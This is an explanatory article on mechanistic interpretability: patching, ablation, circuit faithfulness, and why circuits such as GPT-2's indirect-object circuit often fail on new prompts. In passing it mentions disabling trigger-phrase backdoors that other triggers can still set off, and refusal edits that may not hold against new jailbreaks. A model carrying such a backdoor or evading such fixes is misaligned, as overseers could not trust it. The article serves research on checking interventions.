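# Why localized interventions in neural networks often fail on inputs beyond those used to find them

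## What a localized intervention is and what its success shows

A localized intervention changes only a few internal parts of a neural network. Researchers pick those parts because they affect some behavior on a chosen set of prompts, the texts that a language model receives as input. Such a change can correct a wrong fact, remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, make the model more or less likely to refuse requests, or disable a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger phrase sets off. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal computations produce its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists knowledge editing, steering and monitoring among the field's uses for safety.

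The appeal of a localized intervention is its precision. Retraining a model changes millions or billions of numbers at once, mostly in ways nobody can follow, while an edit to one small place ought to leave the rest alone. But an edit that works on every prompt researchers used to find the place may do nothing on a paraphrase of those prompts. Some parts of a network, however, do the same job on prompts quite unlike the ones that led researchers to them. Knowing exactly what researchers measure when they localize a behavior helps explain how both outcomes are possible.

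### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer holds two kinds of part. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP blocks, which are small networks of artificial neurons, work on each token's vector separately. Both kinds add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so that the state of a token after layer l is

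h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where, in the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and f(l) the output of its MLP block. The usual name for this running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers pass information to one another through it. After the last layer the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. These scores are logits, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

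The additions make localization practical. Each part's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so a researcher can change one term of the sum and leave the others as they were. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat the heads and MLP blocks as the nodes of a graph and each such term as a connection between two nodes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards but still the most common choice for this kind of work, has 32,491 connections. A "component" is anything in the network that one can intervene on: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, a connection, or a direction in activation space. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs on a given prompt.

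### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. The clean run. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The corrupted run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
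3. The patched run. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Researchers usually measure the shift by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divide the change from the patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 logits lost, a score of 0.75. The researcher then repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

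Patching can also run in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this tests whether the behavior needs a component, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behavior. If a part C works only when parts A and B both supply their signal, restoring A alone does nothing, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behavior. If C needs a signal from only one of them, restoring A alone restores the behavior and corrupting A alone does nothing. So a component that shows no effect in one kind of experiment may still contribute to the behavior.

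The choice of the two prompts matters just as much. In Heimersheim and Nanda's illustration, patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" identifies the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies the parts that handle the language. Patching does not reveal anything the network does identically on both prompts. How the prompt is corrupted also matters. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers behind factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another subject.

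Ablation, like patching, replaces a component's activation, but its purpose is to see what the model loses. Three kinds are common. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its activation from another prompt. That prompt is usually a corrupted one, in which case resample ablation is the same operation as patching corrupted values into a clean run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that these methods remove different information. Zeros can push the network into states it would never reach by itself. Means and resampled values keep it closer to normal, but they remove only the information that varies across the prompts.

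Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They use a toy transformer whose weights are compiled from a known program, so what it computes is certain. At each position, it outputs the share of earlier characters that are the letter x. The only information the model uses from one of its connections is the token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the output doesn't change and the connection doesn't count. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and concluded that automatic search methods, which used resampling, missed part of it. All three methods scored perfectly when tested against the circuit defined by resample ablation.

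The same logic applies to ordinary language models. Many experiments build their prompts from a template, a fixed sentence frame whose slots take different names, places or numbers. If every prompt shares one frame, a mean or resample ablation leaves intact whatever the network computes from the frame alone. A paraphrase changes the frame, which the experiment held constant.

### From scores to a circuit

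Researchers use the effects of single components to find a circuit, a small subgraph of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's behavior on a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the standard method in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Researchers first collect a dataset of prompts that represent the task, called the discovery set. For every connection e and every prompt x, they compute a score s(e; x), which measures how much ablating e changes the output on x. They average each connection's scores over the discovery set and rank the connections. Then they keep the smallest group of top-ranked connections that reproduces enough of the model's behavior on held-out prompts, generally 80% or more.

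Exact scores take a lot of compute because each connection needs its own run on each prompt, so most recent work approximates them. Edge attribution patching multiplies the difference between a connection's corrupted and clean activations by a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the input that the connection feeds. It scores all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass. But the slope at a single point can be misleading, because it may be near zero at the clean prompt even when moving to the corrupted prompt changes the output a great deal. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues averaged the slope over several steps between the two prompts. They looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's connections and recovered at least 85% of its performance.

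The share recovered is the circuit's faithfulness. In the form that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for localization methods, adopt, it reads

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

G is the full model, C is the circuit (in practice, the model with everything outside the circuit ablated), and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with everything ablated. The function m measures the behavior, usually as the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right for the corrupted prompt. Subtracting m(∅) removes whatever difference remains when everything is ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. A circuit can score above 1 if it omits components that work against the right answer, and a bad circuit can score below 0.

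Faithfulness is also normally an average. Miller and colleagues found that a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small matched the full model on average but differed greatly from it on many individual prompts. That finding should be discounted somewhat, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced the most extreme single-prompt values to prompts on which the full model barely shows the behavior. On those prompts, the denominator of the faithfulness score is close to zero, so small discrepancies produce extreme values.

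To compare two circuits directly, researchers use edge overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. A low overlap does not prove that the model does two different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections specific to one frequency band also worked on the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Hanna and colleagues found that high overlap did not guarantee faithfulness. To know whether a circuit transfers, meaning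 that it works on prompts other than those it came from, researchers have to test it on those prompts.

### What an average leaves out

The recipe averages over the discovery set, so the average alone gives no information about prompts outside that set. An invented example with two components and two templates illustrates this.

Suppose a model performs a task equally well on template A and template B, with a logit difference of 2 on each. A difference of 0 would mean that the model cannot do the task. Component a produces the entire difference on template A, and component b produces it on template B. A researcher who does not know this assembles a discovery set in which 90% of the prompts happen to follow template A.

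| Component | Effect on template A | Effect on template B | Average over the discovery set |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the circuit keeps a and drops b. Its faithfulness over the discovery set is 1.8/2, or 0.9, which is well above the usual threshold, but it is 1 on template A and 0 on template B. The researcher then ablates a to remove the behavior. The average logit difference falls from 2 to 0.2, a drop of 90%, which looks like a success. But the ablation removes the behavior only on template A and leaves it intact on template B, so a user whose phrasing matches template B will notice no change.

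These measurements are correct, but a network that behaves differently on template B can produce the same ones. Consider a second invented network, in which a carries 1.8 logits and b carries 0.2 on every prompt. It yields the same average scores, the same circuit, the same faithfulness and the same 90% drop after the ablation. But in this network the drop is also 90% on template B, so the intervention carries over, whereas it fails in the first network.

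Could the researcher have told the two apart? In this case yes, by looking at single prompts. In the second network b's effect never varies, while in the first it is 0 on most prompts and 2 on a tenth of them, which gives a standard deviation three times the mean. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that circuit research should do this kind of accounting as a matter of course. In their terms, the quantity that the recipe estimates is

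μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)],

the expected effect S of connection e over a distribution of clean prompts x and corrupted prompts x′. Change the distribution and μ(e) changes with it. When they computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with edge attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. A spread like that does not prove that the model has separate routes for separate templates, but it does mean that a connection's importance is not a fixed property of the connection.

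Common practice somewhat favors the opposite approach. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition run on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, methods that filter out components with unstable contributions did particularly well at finding circuits. Such filtering is sensible if the instability is noise, but in the first invented network it would make b even more likely to be discarded. Mueller and colleagues hold back a private test set, which for one of their tasks contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. This guards against circuits that depend on particular names, but new names alone don't introduce a new template.

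Looking at the spread also can't reveal a component that is inactive on the whole discovery set. If every prompt in the set uses template A, component b scores exactly 0 on all of them, and no statistic computed from those prompts can distinguish it from a component that never does anything. The researcher can either try template B or find out what makes the network use a in one case and b in the other. The second option is a question about mechanism (the step-by-step computation from input to output) rather than location.

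Specialists recognize that a successful intervention is evidence only about the inputs tested. Heimersheim and Nanda write that patching "does not make statements for model behaviour outside these specific distributions" of prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a successful patch as evidence of causal relevance only on the tested distribution, and requires transfer to held-out examples before calling the evidence for a circuit strong. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse more often, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. The experiment does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks,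 which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Overstatement tends to happen in the summary, where "ablating this lowered the behavior by 90% on these prompts" becomes "this is where the model does it".

The averages are equally consistent with both invented networks, so none of this is evidence that an intervention will fail on new prompts. Which network real models resemble is an empirical question. Wu and colleagues lean toward the first because they found that different templates activate different circuits. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict what steering a task circuit will do on new templates.

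### Kinds of new case

"New inputs" can mean many different kinds of input, and a result on one kind gives little evidence about another. The cases below run roughly from mild to severe.

- Fresh samples of one template. The frame stays and new names, places or numbers fill the slots. The main danger is that the discovery set was too small or the scores too noisy. Wu and colleagues reduced this instability with a better scoring rule.
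- Paraphrases. "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes, say, "The city where you would find the Eiffel Tower is". These are not always worse than fresh samples. When Méloux and colleagues redrew their discovery sets at random from the same prompts, the resulting circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.56, against 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. (The paraphrase figure leaves out one of their three tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.)
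- Harder or reordered versions of the task. A standard test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", calls for "Mary". Rai and colleagues vary tasks like this one by adding a third person, by switching from active to passive, or by replacing names with single letters.
- New triggers. Someone repairs a backdoor after studying one trigger phrase, and then a different phrase sets off the same behavior.
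- Other ways of drawing out the same knowledge. A model that no longer answers a direct question may still pick the right option from a list, or use the fact as a step in solving some other problem.
- Further training. Here the network itself changes. After more training its weights are no longer the ones on which anyone measured the effect, so even the original discovery set has to go through the model again.

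## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, tested on new prompts

GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification is the most studied circuit in any language model. Since 2022, researchers have tested it on new objects, new sentence frames, and prompts written to break it.

The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, while "John", the subject, appears twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, and the indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

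### The algorithm and its heads

Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Their circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They sort these into seven types by what each head attends to and what it writes. A head's label gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

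| Type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" onto the word after its first mention ("went") |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read this information from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
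| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying when someone ablates the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals. One identifies the name to avoid, wherever it stands, and the other identifies the position to avoid, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from prompts that reversed or randomized one signal at a time. The resulting logit difference was close to

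2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed (a random name counts as 0). Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. It is probably relative position that counts, because patching from prompts with a longer opening changed nothing.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it, as well as the circuit's own heads at positions where they play no part in the explanation. It replaced their outputs with averages over prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names, which preserved information about the sentence frame. It left all the MLP blocks intact. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

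The circuit did worse on a harder test, which checked whether it and the full model still behaved alike after the same heads were removed from both. A search for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, almost the size of the whole effect.

### Prompts that repeat the right answer

If the model discards every name that occurs twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part of the prompt where John gives something. GPT-2 small then assigned the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

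This supports the explanation, since it pointed to a real weakness, although the researchers admit that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit. But the algorithm doesn't account for the other 76.6% of prompts. It discards both names and so has nothing left to output, yet the model usually got the answer right.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. Their "DoubleIO" prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, so both names occur twice. Their "TripleIO" prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench", making three mentions of Mary and two of John. The algorithm should fail on both. If the model suppresses whichever name is most frequent, it should answer "John" on TripleIO prompts. They used 200 prompts of each kind and defined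 faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Measure | Ordinary prompts | DoubleIO prompts | TripleIO prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference in the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference in the circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better on TripleIO prompts than the model whose behavior it is meant to explain. The model's logit difference is about two thirds lower on these prompts than on ordinary ones, while the circuit's doesn't fall at all.

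Nainani and colleagues traced this odd result to the way researchers test circuits. They call it "S2 hacking", after S2, the usual label for the second mention of the subject. On a DoubleIO prompt it works as follows:

1. In the full model, the second "Mary" and the second "John" both feed the duplicate-token heads. Head 3.0 responds to the two repetitions about equally.
2. In ordinary prompts only John's name repeats, so the circuit includes paths into these heads from the second "John" and from no other word. The test replaces whatever arrives from elsewhere, including the second "Mary", with averages.
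3. The later heads now receive clear information about John's repetition and almost none about Mary's. S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about equally between the two names in the full model, but in the circuit it favors John by more than two to one.
4. The name movers therefore avoid John and copy "Mary", which is correct.

The researchers know which name is the subject, and they keep the paths from its second mention while ablating the others, which effectively builds the answer into the circuit. The full model has to identify the subject from the prompt. It still ranks the right name higher on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts, perhaps because S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when nothing is ablated.

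To find out how the full model handles these prompts, Nainani and colleagues looked for a new circuit for each variant. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's DoubleIO score close to the model's, whereas restoring paths from the first had little effect. The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 connections to the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, for edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. Their faithfulness is 0.77 and 0.78.

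The researchers conclude that the original circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", which is fair as a description of the heads but too generous as a description of the circuit. Some of the overlap in heads comes from the method, since the researchers started with the old circuit and looked for what to add, but they also scanned the whole model for more name movers and S-inhibition heads and found no important ones. However, someone with only the original circuit would have predicted a logit difference of 3.17 on TripleIO prompts, more than twice the true value. The new circuits are also less faithful than the original was on its own task, which suggests that unidentified parts of the model matter more on these prompts.

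The distinction between heads and connections would matter to anyone planning an intervention. On an ordinary prompt, cutting the paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads should remove the main signal favoring one name over the other. On a DoubleIO prompt, the information about Mary's repetition would still get through, so the same cut might push the model toward "John". Nainani and colleagues didn't try this, so it is only a prediction from their account. Ablating a name mover looks safer, because those heads have the same function on both kinds of prompt.

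### Trouble on ordinary prompts

S2 hacking appears only on the new prompts, but the method of ablation also affects the circuit's score on the old ones. Miller and colleagues varied the test that had produced the 87% figure, and the score moved with almost every choice they made:

- Wang and colleagues describe a circuit made of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100%.
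- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence, without making exceptions for the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores.
- Averages taken over more prompts gave higher scores.

A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit too.

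One factor that Miller and colleagues examined was the order of the names in the prompt. "ABBA" prompts mention the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John … Mary"), and "BABA" prompts mention the subject first. The original dataset mixes the two, and the circuit was consistently more faithful on BABA prompts, so the 87% is an average of two different results.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and compared the outputs of the model and the circuit for all million pairs. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that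 the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.6%.

Those figures come from an unusually severe test. A prompt about giving a basketball at the house could receive activations from a prompt about giving a drink in the garden. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that the proposed algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. That is reasonable, but their measure also covers every possible next word, and on the worst pairs the circuit's top prediction was often "them". The circuit was originally proposed to explain only the choice between two names.

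The results of their milder test are more worrying. With places and objects matched, as in the original dataset, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. In one of the bad cases, which uses an ordinary template, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 above its next choice.

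Prompts about kisses and necklaces were common among the worst cases in the severe test. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, though they did not identify which ones. By contrast, in the same search on a circuit for comparing years, the circuit's top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, where the model is wrong and the circuit is right. With average values as replacements, the circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those that it gets wrong. Only two answers were possible, so the circuit chose the correct name on the other 84.8% of the model's errors. Its faithfulness in this test was still 0.956, because that score is an average and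 the model's errors are rare, making up less than 1% of prompts in one of the paper's test sets.

The result depends on the type of ablation here too. When Zhang and colleagues used values from other prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers dropped to 91.2% and its faithfulness to 0.644.

The errors that the circuit fails to reproduce come at least partly from heads it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues restored heads at 63 further positions, chosen because they helped reproduce errors. On prompts not used to choose them, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same size reproduced fewer errors, as did simply raising the score of the wrong name. Someone who looked only inside the original circuit to correct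 the model's errors would therefore miss much of what causes them.

### One circuit per prompt

All of these tests start from a single circuit that researchers found by averaging over many prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method asks why an attention head looks where it looks. The score that decides how much a token d attends to a token s has the form

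score = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s),

where x(d) and x(s) are the two tokens' vectors and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. Standard linear algebra splits Ω into pairs of directions. Each earlier component contributes to the score by writing along some of these directions, and Franco and colleagues treat each combination of a component and a direction as a possible signal. They remove the most influential signals, one after another, until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The signals they had to remove become the connections of the circuit, and the same procedure then applies to the heads that sent them. It takes one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so it avoids the choice of replacement values that caused so much trouble above.

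The GPT-2 small circuits fell into two clean groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. Within each group, the choice among the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. So the effect of wording on the circuit can differ greatly between models, even on the same task.

The two GPT-2 groups shared many signals but differed most clearly in those reaching name mover 9.9, the most important single head in the circuit. On BABA prompts, four heads mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 attends to it because of that mark. This can't work on ABBA prompts, where the indirect object comes first, so 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These details are tentative because a language model wrote the signal descriptions, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals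 had descriptions that passed a statistical check. The measured difference between the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions.

The effect of name order is consistent with several earlier results. The position signal is the stronger of the two S-inhibition signals, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness differs between the two orders. Nainani and colleagues also found that the model does better on DoubleIO prompts when the indirect object comes first, and that head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name appeared first. The original circuit probably averages over two somewhat different ways of doing the task. This resembles the invented network with one component for each template, except that here the two ways share most of their heads.

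The pattern extends across languages. Franco and colleagues tested the multilingual model mGPT on the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. The model mostly used the same components for translations of a prompt, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

Direct tests of transfer also suggest that one circuit does not cover the whole task. Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of versions of this task in GPT-2 small. In every pair, at least one version's circuit did not work on the other version's prompts.

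Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found much more stability, at least in the final step. Munigety patched single heads at the last word of the prompt and measured how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs each one restored. The new places and objects were words absent from the original set. The new frame had a different opening and replaced "John gave a drink to" with "it was John who handed a drink to".

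| Head | Original prompts | New places and objects | New sentence frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 9.6 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10.0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10.7 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.54 |

These effects hardly change. Munigety also tried eight new names and says the same pattern of heads held for them. The model favored the correct name on all of those prompts, but Munigety gives no scores for individual heads.

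This result is compatible with that of Franco and colleagues. Patching a name mover's output tests what the head contributes, and head 9.9 can contribute the same thing while using different signals to find the name. The new frame is also a milder change than DoubleIO because it keeps the basic structure of the task, with two names followed by a repeat of the subject.

Smaller components transferred less well. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many directions, only some of which are active at once, on activations from layer 9. Some directions were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating such a direction lowered that name's advantage by an average of 0.89 logits with the original prompts, 0.79 with new places and objects, and only 0.42 in the new sentence frame. The directions were still strongly active in the new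 frame, so checking their activity alone would not have predicted the weaker effect. The decline also varied widely between names. The effect fell from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary" and from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid".

New names caused a different problem. For names such as Anna and Peter, the most active direction was one of three outside the ten that Munigety had singled out. Each of these three was shared by several names, and the original ranking had not identified them because it was designed to find directions specific to one of the 16 original names.

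## Whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another

Results from a single task in a single small model can't show how often circuits transfer in general. Rai and colleagues ran a much wider test, with four tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (The last two have seven to eight billion parameters, about sixty times as many as GPT-2 small.) One task was indirect object identification. The other three were:

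- Entity binding. The prompt places a key in box D and a rose in box C, then breaks off after "Box D contains the". The right answer is "key".
- Addition, such as "10 + 50 =".
- Sequence completion. The prompt repeats an earlier sequence and breaks off, and the model has to continue it as before.

They wrote 32 versions of these tasks and changed one thing at a time, such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the item that the question asks about. For each version they found a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections, and then tested it on 200 held-out prompts from its own version and from others. The shortfall of circuit i on version j is

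Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j),

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. In other words, it is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the one found on j itself. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the random variation between test sets.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
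| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs and so dominates the totals, which makes the differences between tasks more informative. Every pair of sequence-completion versions transfers in both directions, while only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs do. Any loss of faithfulness beyond the noise counts as a failure, whether it is slight or nearly complete.

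Faithfulness sometimes fell sharply. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer and edge overlap both declined gradually as the positions got further apart, with overlap falling from 0.60–0.76 for neighboring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret because either the computation for one version includes everything the other version needs, or the two computations are different but share some parts. Addition in Llama-3.1-8B looks like an example of the first. A circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but one found mainly on sums of two worked only on those. In a case like this, a researcher who starts with the harder version gets a circuit that covers both.

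### One circuit with two mechanisms

An obvious remedy is to put every known version into the discovery set. To see what such a mixture produces, Rai and colleagues deliberately combined tasks that have little in common. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
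| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither separate circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, because it contains both circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

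So a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit carries out a single computation. Addition and entity binding are obviously different tasks, but two templates for the same task could produce the same kind of mixed circuit without anyone noticing. Such a circuit is still useful for the versions in the discovery set, but it may fail on a version outside the set that needs connections neither half contains.

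Rai and colleagues propose separating such mixtures by sorting the prompts before averaging their scores. They record which connections matter on each prompt, group prompts with similar records, and find one circuit per group. On a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, this method produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

The method worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs of versions in which neither circuit transferred, it put most prompts from different versions into different groups. But the resulting circuits divided the versions clearly in only four of the seven, and random grouping also showed a division in two. On the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. How to assign a new prompt to the right group is also an open question, and the most important one for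 predicting whether an intervention will work on that prompt.

### Agreement between subject and verb

Wu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from different evidence. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between verb forms such as "likes" and "like". Their templates were 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural form, and they found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

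They also took two prompts with different frames and tested each one's circuit on the other. They scored each circuit by the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit found on this prompt | Circuit found on the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

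On the teachers prompt, the borrowed circuit favored the wrong verb form. Wu and colleagues say it was meant to favor plural verbs but favored singular ones. The prompt they print implies the reverse, since "The teachers the parent" calls for a singular verb, as in "The teachers the parent likes". They conclude that the circuit actively pushed the model in the wrong direction.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. In this kind of test, every connection outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt. Here that prompt is "The teachers the parents", which requires the other verb form, so the model would favor the wrong form even if the circuit contributed nothing. The borrowed circuit did not transfer, but without the model's score on the corrupted prompt, we can't tell from the value of −0.224 whether it reversed the effect or only failed to carry the signal.

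On the senators prompt, by contrast, the borrowed circuit kept most of the effect, even though the two circuits have an overlap of only 0.13. One pair of prompts isn't enough to establish how common either outcome is, but it shows that a circuit can transfer successfully despite low overlap.

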